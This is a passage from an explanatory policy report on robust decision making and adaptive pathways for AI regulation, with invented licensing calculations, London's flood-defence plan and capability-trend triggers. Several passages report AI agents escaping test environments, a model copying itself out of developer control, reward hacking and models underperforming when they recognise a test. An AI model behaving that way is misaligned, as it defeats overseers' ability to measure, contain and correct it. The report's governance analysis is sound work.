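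Much of this dispute depends on whether good evidence will arrive while officials can still use it. The British scholar David Collingridge described an early form of the evidence dilemma in 1980, arguing that a technology is easiest to control before anyone can foresee its effects. The Hugging Face break-in gave a warning before any catastrophe, which gives some support to those who would wait. But officials learned of it because OpenAI disclosed it, and the EU's rules did not clearly cover it at the time.

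## How does robust decision making work?

Officials who disagree about how likely an AI catastrophe is may still agree on what to do about it, and robust decision making (RDM) is a method for finding out whether they can. Analysts simulate each policy in hundreds or thousands of possible futures and describe the conditions under which it fails. Officials then look for a policy that does acceptably well in most of those futures, without first having to say which is most likely.

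The method grew out of an argument at RAND about what computer models are good for. When Argentina seized the Falkland Islands in 1982, sceptics at RAND challenged their colleagues who modelled combat to predict how the war would go. The British fleet would take about two months to arrive, and everyone knew which forces each side had. The modellers declined, saying their models gave insight, not predictions. The sceptics wondered what use that insight was if nobody could trust the predictions. One answer is that a model too crude to predict the future can still show which plans depend on a particular guess about it. Lempert and Popper trace RDM to the early 1990s, when they were working separately on climate change and on eastern Europe's move from communism to market economies. With Bankes, they set out the method in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003).

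### The steps

An RDM analysis usually goes as follows.

1. Officials and others with a stake in the decision agree on their goals and on which policies to compare.
2. They list what they are uncertain about and set a plausible range for each item.
3. Analysts build a computer model of how the policies work and run each policy through many futures. A future is one combination of values from those ranges.
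4. They count a policy as failing in a future if it misses a fixed target, or if its regret (its shortfall from the best available policy) is above a set limit.
5. They look for conditions that the failures have in common, a step known as scenario discovery.
6. Officials compare the policies' weaknesses, change the policies to deal with them, and go through the steps again.

In 2000, Robalino and Lempert used an early version of the method to ask whether governments should subsidise clean technology as well as tax carbon emissions. Their model had 30 uncertain inputs, such as the future cost of solar power and how quickly businesses learn from one another about new equipment. They kept only futures that fitted the previous 50 years of economic growth and energy use, then chose 1,611 that differed from one another as much as possible. Emissions in the middle of the century still varied by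 up to ten times across these futures.

A carbon tax alone did best if climate change did little damage and clean technology spread easily. Otherwise, a tax combined with a subsidy did best. The combination was also the safer choice, because it was only slightly worse than the tax alone in the first case, while the tax alone was much worse in the others. Robalino and Lempert then used a computer to search the inputs they had not yet examined for futures that contradicted this result, and found none.

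### Finding the conditions for failure

*Structuring Decisions Under Deep Uncertainty* (Helgeson 2018), a philosopher's study of these methods, gives an example of scenario discovery from California. Groves and Lempert compared 24 ways of managing water supply on the state's south coast up to 2030. They tested the plan that looked best under the state's own demand forecast in 500 futures that differed in 16 uncertain inputs. They counted the plan as failing in a future if another plan was cheaper by more than a set amount.

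An algorithm then searched for simple groups of futures that contained many failures and few successes. Groves and Lempert chose two groups. In "Rapid Growth" the plan supplied too little water, and in "Soft Landing" it paid for more water than people needed. Three of the 16 inputs defined the groups: population growth, how much water people would save anyway, and the cost of using water more efficiently.

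The two groups together contained 75% of all the failures, a share that analysts call coverage. A little over 60% of the futures in each group were failures, a share they call density. So the plan succeeded in almost 40% of the futures in the groups, and a quarter of its failures were outside them. Analysts accept these errors because officials can discuss three conditions much more easily than 16.

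### An invented example: licensing AI models

This example extends the minister's invented choice between the current AI rules and licensing. As before, *p* is the probability of a catastrophe under the current rules, and a catastrophe costs 1,000. Let *e* be the share of that danger that licensing removes and *k* the cost of licensing. Licensing then prevents an average loss of 1000 × *p* × *e*. Licensing beats the current rules when

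1000*pe* > *k*

If licensing costs 8 and removes 80% of the danger, it is worth having when *p* is above 8 ÷ (1000 × 0.8), or 1%. If it removes only 20%, *p* has to be above 4%. The table shows this threshold for these and other cases.

| Cost of licensing | Removes 20% of the danger | Removes 50% | Removes 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2% | 0.8% | 0.5% |
| 8 | 4% | 1.6% | 1% |
| 16 | 8% | 3.2% | 2% |

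Suppose one official thinks *p* is 2% and another thinks it is 6%. If licensing costs 8 and removes 80% of the danger, both should want it, so they don't need to agree on *p*. If it removes only 20%, they should disagree about licensing. A study of how well licensing works could therefore settle their dispute, but a study of *p* that moved their estimates to 3% and 5% would not, because they should still agree in the first case and disagree in the second.

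A real analysis would use a computer and thousands of futures, but 45 are enough to show the procedure. They combine five values of *p* (0.1%, 0.5%, 2%, 5% and 10%) with the table's three values of *e* and three of *k*. If officials count a policy as failing when its regret is more than 5, the current rules fail in 18 futures and licensing fails in 14.

The current rules fail mostly when *p* is at least 5%. That group of 18 futures contains 15 of their 18 failures, so its coverage and density are both 83%. If licensing must also remove at least half of the danger, the group shrinks to 12 futures. The current rules fail in all 12, but the smaller group misses a third of their failures. Licensing fails mostly when *p* is 0.5% or less and the cost is 8 or more, conditions that hold in 11 of its 14 failures.

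Officials can now ask how likely the dangerous futures would have to be to justify licensing. If all futures within a group are equally likely, licensing is better on average by about 28 when *p* is at least 5%, and worse by 5 when *p* is lower. So licensing is the better choice for anyone who thinks there is more than about a 15% chance that *p* is at least 5%. Someone who cannot give a figure for *p* may still be able to say whether that chance is above or below 15%.

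The last step is to improve the policies. Licensing fails when it is expensive and the danger is small, so officials might consider licensing only the few most capable models. Suppose this narrower policy costs half as much and removes 90% as much danger.

| Policy | Failures before adding the narrow licence | Failures after adding it | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current rules | 18 | 20 | 76 |
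| Full licensing | 14 | 17 | 15.8 |
| Narrow licensing | – | 6 | 7.8 |

The narrow licence fails in only 6 of the 45 futures. In five of these, the danger is very small and licensing is at its most expensive, so officials could repeat the process and look for a cheaper way to run the scheme.

### Agreeing on a policy without agreeing on the odds

Policy analysis that relies on forecasts starts by asking experts to agree on a probability, *p*. Opponents of a policy can then attack the forecast instead of the policy, and a sound policy may be rejected because the forecast is weak. Robust decision making (RDM) starts with the policies, and analysts then look for the conditions under which each would be a mistake. In *The use of decision making under deep uncertainty in the IPCC* (2024), a history of how the UN's climate science panel has handled uncertainty, Lempert, Lawrence and colleagues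 argue that people often find it easier to agree on what to do than on the facts that would justify it.

According to Lempert, Lawrence and colleagues, the US Bureau of Reclamation and seven states used robust decision making to look for ways to make the Colorado River basin less vulnerable to water shortages, and Costa Rica used it to assess its national climate plan.

RDM could help most with officials who delay because they think they need a reliable probability before they can act. They would only need to judge whether *p* is above 1%, which may be much easier than estimating *p* itself. For officials whose range for *p* includes that threshold, RDM can only show them what to investigate. It would not remove a fear of blame, although a published list of the conditions under which a policy fails might make an honest mistake easier to defend.

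The method also differs from planning for the worst case. The maxmin rule would judge each AI policy only by the worst future on the list, while RDM analysts more often count the futures in which a policy does acceptably well. Counting has a serious weakness for AI, because a failure that wastes some money counts the same as one that lets millions of people die. Officials can reduce this problem by setting separate limits for deaths and costs, or by also comparing the largest regrets. In the example, the current rules and full licensing fail about equally often, but the largest regret under the current rules is nearly five times as big.

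### Judgements that affect the result

Analysts can reintroduce probabilities without noticing when they choose which futures to test. Suppose the analysts in the invented example had added two more low values of *p*, 0.2% and 0.3%. Licensing would then fail in 26 of the 63 futures, and the current rules would still fail in 18. Licensing failed less often than the current rules in the original list, so the additions would reverse the ranking even though nothing about AI or licensing had changed. Counting futures treats each as equally important, so a list with many low values of *p* favours the current rules in much the same way as a belief that *p* is low.

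More elaborate studies face the same difficulty. Rennels and colleagues considered the climate policy with the smallest average regret across their 100 models, as well as the one with the smallest maximum regret. An ordinary average gives every model the same weight, so anyone who thinks some models are more credible would want a different average. A reader of *Model based policy analysis under deep uncertainty*, an online introduction to these methods, objected in a comment that the choice of scenarios is arbitrary. The author agreed that the objection was justified and replied that there are methods for choosing, along with some "judgment calls". Analysts can at least make the judgement visible by saying how likely a group of futures has to be before the choice of policy changes, as with the 15% above. Even that figure depends on assuming that the futures within each group are equally likely.

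The ranges are judgements too. Helgeson points out that a wider range tends to make an uncertain quantity matter more in scenario discovery. If experts allow *p* to vary from 0.1% to 10% but are confident that licensing removes 70% to 80% of the danger, almost everything in the analysis will probably appear to depend on *p*, but this may be only because the experts were overconfident about licensing.

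Helgeson is most useful on how analysts frame a decision before anyone compares the options. Standard decision theory starts from a finished table of policies, possible futures and results. RDM gives much more attention to how people build that table, but it usually starts with one policy and identifies the groups of futures in which that policy fails. A ministry that starts with the current rules will learn that they fail when the danger is high. If it starts with licensing, it will learn that licensing fails when the danger is low and the cost is high. Both findings are true, but the first encourages a debate about catastrophe and the second a debate about burdens on business.

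One remedy is to repeat the analysis with each policy as the starting point. Helgeson notes that this fits poorly with the usual view in decision theory that deliberation should end in a single correct description of the problem. Several descriptions probably help officials, because a minister who has seen only one may not realise there are others.

When analysts measure failure by regret, the result also depends on which policies they compare. Adding the narrow licence raised the number of futures in which the current rules fail from 18 to 20, because the narrow licence beat the current rules in two futures where full licensing had been too expensive to beat them. A fixed target avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on the alternatives. Helgeson describes an example by Brown and colleagues in which Boston's reservoirs fail if the chance of meeting the demand for water in any year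 is below 95%. A similar target for AI would require officials to say how much danger they accept, which some respondents in the national security survey felt too uncertain to do.

The model may be the weakest part of an RDM analysis of AI. The narrow licence looked good in the example because it was assumed to remove 90% as much danger as full licensing. If it removed only 60% as much, it would fail in 19 futures instead of 6, and full licensing would again fail least often. Robalino and Lempert could reject futures that did not fit 50 years of economic data, but nobody has comparable records of how developers respond to licensing or how often a safety rule prevents a loss of control. Analysts can vary such assumptions over a wide range, but then almost any policy will fail in some futures, and the data will rule out very few of them.

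### Futures that nobody listed

A computer can only test futures that somebody has given it the means to describe. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) makes this point about decision theory in general, which deals with "known unknowns" but not unknown unknowns. In all 45 futures of the licensing example, licensing makes people safer. If it instead drove developers to a country with no safety testing and so increased the danger, *e* would be negative, and licensing would be worse than the current rules at every value of *p*. Running a million futures would not reveal this possibility if *e* always stayed between 20% and 80%.

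In *Dark Speculation* (2025), Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues propose a way to lengthen the list. An agency would write a detailed story about an AI catastrophe that has never happened, such as a terrorist using AI to make a nerve agent and releasing it on the New York subway. Insurance underwriters would then estimate how often such an event might happen and how much damage it would do. The agency would combine their estimates with those for catastrophes that have occurred and publish the results. It would then repeat the process with new stories for as long as another round seemed worth the cost.

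If underwriters thought the event in a story had a 0.5% chance of happening each year and would cost $40 billion, the story would add $200 million to the estimated average annual loss. An analyst who relied only on past events would leave that out. In a mathematical model by Carpenter and colleagues, such an analyst always underestimates the danger compared with one who uses the stories. But the model assumes that the underwriters' errors about losses average out to zero, and Carpenter and colleagues concede that this can't be checked without a real catastrophe. If underwriters consistently exaggerated, adding more stories could make the total less accurate.

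Carpenter and colleagues recognise that frightening stories could lead to overreaction. Their main safeguard is to keep the writers separate from the underwriters, who would be free to give a lurid story a very low probability. This is a sensible precaution against probability neglect. It would work less well if the underwriters were as frightened as everyone else, a case the paper also covers.

The proposal has a partial precedent. Under the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act, American insurers already have to estimate their losses from hypothetical attacks. In one exercise, a car bomb spreads radioactive caesium from a particular street corner in Atlanta. Insurers had to estimate how much they would lose but not how likely the attack was, so the exercise shows that underwriters can do the easier half of the job. Anyone estimating a probability would also have to decide which similar attacks to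 include, because a bomb at that exact corner will almost certainly never go off.

Publishing the stories could also help people who want to cause harm. Carpenter and colleagues add that an AI system with harmful aims might avoid the actions humans had prepared for and choose one they had not imagined. Keeping some stories secret would reduce both dangers but make those stories harder for outsiders to check. Carpenter and colleagues report no trial of the procedure on AI, and they say the best way to find out whether the idea is useful is to try it.

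Officials could use the stories without trusting the underwriters' probabilities. A story about developers moving abroad, for example, would prompt analysts to include negative values of *e* in an RDM analysis. No collection of stories will be complete, but each new one can expose an assumption everybody had overlooked.

### Has anyone used RDM for AI policy?

There appears to be no published RDM analysis of a real decision about AI, although several people have proposed one. *Decision-Making under Deep Uncertainty*, a series on the Effective Altruism Forum, a site for discussing how to do the most good, proposes an "agent-based" model of AI governance, in which simulated companies, regulators and members of the public each follow their own rules and react to one another. A search algorithm would look for the sets of measures with the best trade-offs between goals, and analysts would then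 test these in tens of thousands of futures. The series' author describes the sketch of the model as rough and preliminary, and told a reader that nobody had yet used these methods for AI governance.

That seems not to have changed much since. *Tactical and operational exploratory modeling for AI*, a more recent proposal for software or a consultancy to help AI policy groups test their plans, says its author also knew of nobody doing this. The plans would have to cope with shocks such as a Chinese blockade of Taiwan, where many advanced chips are made. The proposal warns that if several groups used the same model, they might fail together in a situation the model left out. Governments would face the same problem if they all relied on one model of AI risk.

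Academic work has come close to applying the method to AI policy. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) treats AI regulation as a case of deep uncertainty and recommends rules that officials can introduce early and adjust quickly. *Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions* (2026) uses generative AI to rewrite and evaluate many scenarios. This could help people imagine more futures, but a language model's evaluation of a scenario is harder to check than a formula like the one for licensing, where anyone can change a number and see how the result changes. *The coordination gap in frontier AI safety policies* (2026) cites the literature on RDM, including a 2025 study by Mangin and colleagues that applied it to British state support for nuclear programmes.

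RAND, where robust decision making began, has used other methods to study AI. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of an exercise called "Robot Insurgency", in which participants acted as senior members of the US National Security Council and recommended a response to an AI crisis. Such exercises can reveal problems that nobody had listed, but four runs are too few to map the conditions under which a policy fails. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy* (2026), Frelinger and Mueller argue that the United States should prioritize measures that would help avoid disaster whatever course advanced AI takes. They are looking for policies that are robust in the ordinary sense of the word, but they rely on argument rather than simulation.

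The gap may exist partly because building a suitable model is often too expensive for the people making the decision. Officials could still start with something as simple as the licensing table, which needs only one line of algebra and shows which disagreements affect the choice. A full RDM analysis would be easiest for a familiar harm such as AI-assisted fraud, where analysts could check the model against records of past losses before anyone relied on it.

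## How do adaptive pathways work, and can they keep pace with AI?

The minister in the licensing example had to choose one policy for ten years. Real officials can often change policy later, so a policy that fails in some futures may still be a good first step. An adaptive pathway is a plan for such changes. Officials decide in advance what would make them switch, what they would switch to and how early they must start preparing. Planners developed the approach largely for floods and water supply, where conditions change over decades. AI changes much faster, so officials have far less time to prepare.

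### When a policy stops working

*Dynamic adaptive policy pathways* (Haasnoot, Kwakkel and colleagues, 2013) describes a method that starts with a goal specific enough to tell whether a policy meets it, such as no more than one water shortage every ten years. Analysts then look for each policy's "adaptation tipping point", the conditions under which it stops meeting the goal. The timing of those conditions is uncertain, so each policy has a range of possible "sell-by dates". A rough range, such as 40 to 60 years, is enough.

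The analysts draw the policies as a chart that resembles a metro map. Each policy is a line that ends where the policy stops working, and stations mark where officials can change to another line. In one made-up map, the current policy starts to miss its targets after four years, and officials can change to any of four others. Two work for the rest of the century in every scenario, one lasts only about five years, and the fourth works for the whole century except in one scenario, where officials have to change again. A scorecard beside the map compares the costs and side effects of each route.

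To know when to change policies, officials monitor signposts, which are quantities such as sea level or the area of farmland. They act when a signpost reaches a set value, called the trigger. Most policies take time to put in place, so the signpost has to reach the trigger at least that long before the tipping point.

Haasnoot and colleagues tried the method on the IJsselmeer, a lake that supplies much of the Netherlands with fresh water. They estimated, mostly from expert judgement and earlier studies, that the existing plan would work for about 30 years and that modest improvements would add about ten. Raising the lake's level by more than a metre would work beyond 2100 but wasn't needed yet. Their plan therefore started with the improvements and suggested planning rules to stop new buildings from making it harder to raise the level later. People who favoured strong government, environmental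 protection or free markets would prefer different routes later, but all could accept using water more efficiently first.

### London's flood defences

England's Environment Agency has used adaptive pathways to protect London since 2012. The Thames Barrier, a row of movable gates across the river, closes when a storm or a very high tide threatens the city. Walls protect the riverbanks on both sides of the barrier. The London Climate Change Partnership's *An adaptation pathway in action* (2021) gives the limits of the present defences, and the Environment Agency's *Managing future flood risk and Thames Barrier* gives the dates by which the agency expects to need the next defences.

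| Signpost | Limit | What must be ready by then | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water level at Southend with a 0.1% chance of occurring in any year | 5.24 metres | Downstream walls 30–60 cm higher | 2040 |
| Barrier closures a year, on average | 50 | Upstream walls about 50 cm higher | 2050 |
| Water level at the barrier with a 0.1% chance of occurring in any year | 6.5 metres | An improved or new barrier | 2070 |

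Closures are limited because engineers need time between them for maintenance. The limit is an average because one stormy period can be misleading. The barrier closed 50 times in 2013–14 alone, according to RIA Novosti's *Новую плотину через Темзу придется построить на 20 лет раньше, пишут СМИ* (2026).

The agency has seven options for the barrier and does not have to choose until 2040. Four of them have very similar costs and benefits. All the options require higher walls downstream, so work on the walls can go ahead before the agency chooses. The agency also plans to secure land for every option. The plan is a good example of delaying a decision without being paralysed, because it states how long officials can wait and what they must do to keep their options open. A minister who introduces incident reporting for AI and promises to "review the position" has not said how long the decision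 can wait.

The Environment Agency checks the indicators for its Thames Estuary 2100 plan every five years and updates the plan every ten (*Taking an adaptive approach*). The first full update brought the deadline for the upstream walls forward from 2065 to 2050, and the deadline for choosing a barrier option from 2050 to 2040 (Environment Agency, *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023*). The new deadline for the walls drew on simulations of how often the barrier would close under different tides, storms and river flows (Brand and Haigh, *Thames Barrier future closure numbers tool*). New evidence changed the dates but not the required wall heights.

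Even so, the plan may be running late. Greenwich Wire (2026), citing a Financial Times story, reported that senior officials at the agency think the barrier may need replacing between 2050 and 2060 because it closes more often than expected. The plan allows 30 years between choosing an option and having it in operation, so the agency should choose one between 2020 and 2030. The 2070 deadline came from projections of the water level, but the gates may wear out first, so a plan that monitors the right quantity can still miss a different kind of failure.

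### An invented pathway for AI

The following pathway and its numbers are invented. In the minister's original choice, licensing became the best policy when the probability of catastrophe, *p*, reached 1%, and a ban became the best when it reached 6%. Officials can't measure *p* directly, so they need observable signposts to judge when to switch policies.

| Policy in force | Signpost | Trigger | Next policy |
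|---|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting | Confirmed cases of AI agents escaping from a test | Three in a year | Licensing |
| Licensing | Longest software task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time | Some way below 160 hours | Limit on capability |
| Limit on capability | Share of staged sabotage attempts by AI that safeguards stop | 99% in two successive years | Back to licensing |

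The first trigger would probably have been met already, since the OECD blog post on managing AI risks mentions recent escapes from test environments by agents from Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI and Google. The last row lets officials relax the rules, which might make companies oppose the earlier steps less strongly.

The weakest number is the 160 hours, roughly a month of full-time work. Nobody can calculate how capable an AI system must be before licensing stops being enough, in the way that engineers can calculate how high the Thames can rise before it comes over a wall. The pathway therefore shifts the dispute from *p* to where to set the limit. That may still be progress, because officials who disagree about *p* can each say what they would do if a particular event occurred.

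### Can officials switch in time?

The second signpost resembles the "time horizon" that METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, estimates for each model. A model's time horizon is the length of the tasks it completes about half the time, measured by how long they take a human expert. In January, METR (2026) calculated that the longest time horizon had doubled every 131 days since 2023 (uncertainty range: 107 to 161 days). Among models released since 2024, it had doubled every 89 days.

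If this continues while officials make a rule, the measure will grow by

2^(lead time ÷ doubling time)

With a doubling time of 131 days, growth over a lead time of 18 months (548 days) is 2^4.18, or about 18-fold. To have the rule in force before models reach 160 hours, officials would have to start when models reach about 9 hours (160 ÷ 18). The table also shows the case where the law already gives a regulator the power to act and the regulator needs only two months to use it.

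| Doubling time | Growth in 18 months | Trigger if the rule takes 18 months | Trigger if it takes 2 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 161 days | 11-fold | 15 hours | 123 hours |
| 131 days | 18-fold | 9 hours | 116 hours |
| 107 days | 35-fold | 5 hours | 108 hours |
| 89 days | 71-fold | 2 hours | 100 hours |

The right trigger depends heavily on the doubling time when the lead time is 18 months, but hardly at all when it is two months. With the shorter lead time, officials who disagree about the speed of AI progress could still agree on roughly the same trigger, which is a strong argument for granting powers in advance.

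However, the triggers in the last column are too high for anyone to measure well. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* has warned since May 2026 that its readings above 16 hours are unreliable. In a November update from METR, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) add that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. Officials might therefore have to act at 16 hours, the highest reading they can trust. From there, models would take about 14 months to reach 160 hours if the time horizon doubled every 131 days, or about 10 months if it doubled every 89 days. Either would be too short for a new law that takes 18 months but long enough to use an existing power.

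Errors in the measure can also delay the trigger or set it off early. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis by a pseudonymous blogger, allowed for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a consistent error in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times too high or too low. At 131 days per doubling, an error of that size would shift the trigger date by about five months.

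Progress may also be speeding up. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic is advancing about twice as fast as its historical rate, though METR would not be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. METR based this estimate partly on a 1.9-fold acceleration in one set of benchmark scores and was uncertain of the cause, according to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026). Benchmark scores are not time horizons, so this does not mean the 131 days has halved. But officials who base a trigger on the old trend will act too late if the trend steepens.

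A new law may also take longer than eighteen months. The EU's AI Act took about three years, and a measure that doubles every 131 days would grow about 330-fold in that time. Reviews would also have to be more frequent than London's five-yearly checks on the Thames, because the same measure would grow more than 15,000-fold between checks.

This does not mean that AI becomes 18 times more dangerous in 18 months. METR's tasks are mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and come with clearer instructions than most real work. A model that can do much longer tasks of this kind may be only slightly better at the tasks that matter for a catastrophe, or it may suddenly become able to do them.

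Acting early could also impose needless costs on companies, for example if officials limited capability at 9 hours and progress then stalled at 20. Officials could reduce those costs by setting two triggers. The first would start cheap preparations, such as drafting the rule, hiring testers and passing the law that grants the power. The second would put the rule into force. The early preparations would serve the same purpose as securing land in the Thames plan.

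### Proposals for AI

AI developers adopted a version of this idea before governments did. Holden Karnofsky described it in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. Developers commit in advance that if a model can do a certain dangerous thing, they will have certain safeguards in place or delay the model. For example, if a model could guide a novice through making a weapon of mass destruction, its developer would have to ensure that users could not get that help from it.

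Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all have policies of this kind. According to *The coordination gap in frontier AI safety policies*, these policies firmly commit each company to withhold a model that lacks the required safeguards, and they name who decides. But the triggers are internal to each company, and each policy treats dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons separately. The paper gives examples of dangers that fit no single category, including a cyberattack that disables a biology laboratory's safety systems and a model that copies itself out of a company's control but cannot improve itself further.

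The paper proposes a public register to fill these gaps. A public authority would publish a set of crisis scenarios. AI developers, cloud providers, operators of critical infrastructure and government agencies would each file a plan listing the triggers that would make them act, the actions they would take and the resources they had set aside. The authority would look for gaps and conflicts between the plans. Companies with better plans might get easier access to government contracts, and those that failed to act when they reached their own trigger could forfeit a bond.

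One argument for the register comes from experiments in which a group must pay enough into a common fund to avert a disaster. The paper cites evidence that cooperation collapses when people are unsure how much is enough, even if they all want to succeed. If so, a clear public trigger could help companies and governments act together, even if its exact value is somewhat arbitrary. The Spanish experiment with the shared safe does not contradict this, because participants in every version were uncertain about the amount they needed.

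A second proposal, in *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (Xavier, 2026), covers AI that ministries, courts and other public bodies use themselves. Public bodies would classify each use by the type of danger, the sensitivity of the work and how easily someone could reverse a mistake. Certain capabilities or patterns of incidents would automatically trigger stricter access, independent review or suspension. Public bodies would review the arrangements every three or six months. At 131 days per doubling, METR's measure would grow about 1.6-fold in three months and 2.6-fold in six, so reviewing every three months is worthwhile. The scheme is untested, but it should be among the easiest to try, because a ministry can suspend its own software without waiting for a new law.

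In the OECD blog post, published in December 2026, Régis, Tiedrich and Bérubé present a short guide for policymakers, developed with support from Mila, an AI institute in Montreal. They advise governments to spend less effort on predicting AI risks and more on making society resilient, by reducing its weak points, limiting how far harm can spread and staying able to adapt. Better defences against cyberattacks, for example, could raise the capability level at which models become dangerous. That would give officials more time, though perhaps not much. If the defences doubled the dangerous level from 160 hours to 320, officials would gain one doubling time, or a little over four months. Resilience helps more against harms that stop growing, or where defenders can use the same advances as attackers.

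### Signposts that developers or models can distort

AI signposts are less dependable than measurements of the Thames. Measuring the river does not change how high it rises, but AI developers hold much of the information about their systems and have an interest in the result. If three reported escapes would trigger licensing, a company that opposes licensing has a reason not to report the third.

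Even honest reports of rare events are a poor guide. If escapes happen independently, at an average of three a year, the chance of three or more in any one year is about 58%, so the trigger would fail to go off in about four years out of ten. If the average were only one a year, there would still be an 8% chance of a false alarm each year. Underreporting makes the trigger less reliable. If the average is three but developers report only half of their escapes, the chance that officials see three or more in a year falls from 58% to 19%.

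Haasnoot and colleagues found a similar difficulty with rivers. Extreme floods are too rare and irregular to show quickly whether the climate has changed, so they recommend signposts that change gradually, such as land use and sea level. Capability scores are the closest equivalent for AI. But METR tests only some models, and a test usually takes at least one or two weeks. METR cautions against treating its page of measurements as a complete record of the most capable models. A developer may also use a powerful model internally for months before outsiders can test it.

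A model's behaviour during testing can make its scores too high or too low. METR's reviewers check for "reward hacks", in which a model exploits a flaw in the test to get credit for a task it has not done. If they miss some, the model looks more capable than it is and officials may act too early. If a model recognises a test and performs below its real ability, officials might act too late. That delay would be much worse than acting early if the danger were catastrophic. As a precaution, officials could treat the lack of a reliable result as a trigger in itself, much as several companies did in 2025 over biological weapons.

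### Triggers that people renegotiate

When conditions reach a trigger, the people who agreed to it may want to move it. Haasnoot and colleagues note that policymakers sometimes keep their targets vague, which makes it hard to tell when a policy has failed. Changing the target can also delay action for many years. In the Dutch case, newer modelling suggested that the existing water plan would last about 50 years, rather than the roughly 30 estimated before, if a shortage once in ten years was acceptable. A government could likewise postpone a limit on AI by deciding that a little more danger was acceptable.

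AI companies have openly reserved the option to do this. Anthropic has said that it could lower its required safeguards if another developer passed the same capability threshold without them. One argument for this exception is that a careful company that stops alone may be overtaken by a careless one. But the exception also means that the least careful developer could weaken the commitments of the rest. A trigger that binds every developer by law would avoid this problem within one country, but not between countries.

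Some revisions are sensible, such as the Environment Agency's change to its deadlines when the projections changed. A useful rule would let officials revise a trigger at scheduled reviews, with published reasons, but not in the months after it is reached.

Automatic triggers could also help with ambiguity aversion by making action the default. Suppose the law required licensing to begin at a certain reading unless the legislature voted to stop it. The odds would be just as unknown, but officials who wanted to avoid an ambiguous choice, or the blame for making one, could let the plan proceed. This also makes a badly chosen trigger dangerous, since nobody may want to be responsible for stopping it. False alarms would also damage trust in the remaining triggers, and *The coordination gap* warns that they create pressure to relax the standards.

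### Steps that nobody can reverse

A pathway works only if officials can still switch policies after a signpost changes. London can raise a flood wall a second time, but once a developer has published a model's weights, the numbers that allow anyone to run it, nobody can recall the copies. A licensing rule adopted a month later would apply to new models but leave that one in circulation.

Ordinary use of AI also becomes harder to reverse. According to the OECD blog post, the share of firms using AI in OECD countries rose from 8.7% in 2023 to 20.2% in 2025. A limit on capability that would inconvenience a few companies today could disrupt hospitals and banks once they depend on the most capable models. They would need time to find substitutes, which adds to the lead time, so the trigger has to be lower.

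The greatest difficulty for adaptive pathways is a danger that gives no warning, and the national security practitioners were evenly divided on whether this could happen. If a model could go from harmless to uncontrollable between two tests, the second test would come too late to help. Officials who take that possibility seriously would have to put the trigger before the irreversible step, for example by requiring a developer to pass an independent test before it publishes a model's weights or starts a much larger training run.

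## Do these methods improve officials' decisions?

London has used an adaptive pathway to plan its flood defences since 2012, but nobody can say how much the pathway has helped, because we can't observe how the city would have fared with another planning method. Most evidence on robust decision making (RDM) and adaptive pathways has the same weakness. Experiments suggest that such methods can lead people to choose a different option, often one that does acceptably well in more futures. It is much less clear whether they prevent any harm or make officials more willing to decide.

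### Four things a tool might improve

A decision tool could help an official understand a problem, become more willing to decide, choose a better policy, or get better results from that policy. A minister shown the table of when licensing AI models is worth its cost might see more clearly which facts matter, stop waiting for an exact probability of catastrophe, or choose a policy that better fits their beliefs. The country might then suffer fewer disasters.

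A method that helps officials understand a problem may not help them decide or lead to better outcomes. A minister who sees for the first time how many ways licensing could fail may understand more but become less willing to decide, and even a good choice can turn out badly.

The most important result is whether these methods prevent disasters, but that is very hard to measure when disasters are rare. Suppose a tool leads a government to policies that cut the yearly chance of a disaster from 2% to 1%. The chance of 20 years without a disaster would rise from 67% to 82%, so even 20 such years would be weak evidence that the tool had worked. The studies below measured what people understood, said or chose, not whether disasters were prevented.

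### Scenarios compared with forecasts

The best evidence that a tool can change people's choices comes from an experiment on managing a fishery. In *Testing the Scenario Hypothesis* (2017), Gong, Lempert and colleagues gave participants a computer dashboard for exploring strategies and asked them to recommend one. They randomly assigned participants to see either scenarios, which describe possible futures without probabilities, or forecasts, which include probabilities.

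Andrew Parker, one of the researchers, described the task in Maven's Notebook's *Considering the Role of Individual Cognition When Using Scenarios* (2023). Of the 79 possible combinations of policies, the researchers had identified 18 with relatively high expected value, and five of those were also robust, meaning that they performed well across a wide range of futures. People who saw scenarios and people who saw forecasts explored the options in similar ways and found combinations with high expected value equally often. But those who saw scenarios chose a robust one significantly more often, largely because they paid more attention to the worst futures. Those who saw forecasts were more likely to say that they had imagined a single future and planned for it.

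Because people were assigned to groups at random, the display probably caused the difference. Scenarios seem to have made people's choices more robust without making them worse at finding strategies with high expected value. But robustness doesn't benefit someone who cares only about the average result, so whether a robust choice is better depends on what the person wants.

Drawing more attention to the worst case may not help every official. It would help a minister who had overlooked the possibility of catastrophe. But a minister who follows the maxmin rule already considers only the worst case, so a display that emphasises it could only reinforce the habit and might encourage overreaction.

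Scenarios can also make decisions worse. In an experiment on production planning, some participants saw only past demand for a product, while others also received best-case and worst-case scenarios. Those given scenarios made less accurate forecasts and chose production levels further from the optimum. They tended to focus on whichever scenario matched the latest demand figure and to discount the other.

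### Experts judging real investments

In scenario planning, a less formal method related to RDM, people discuss a few detailed stories about the future instead of running a computer model. Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues (2014), in *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions*, tested it in workshops at three American organisations: a state transport department, an ocean port and a federal transport agency. The participants, who included company executives and government planners, judged real proposals, such as highways and rail lines, and knew that the host organisation would consider their views.

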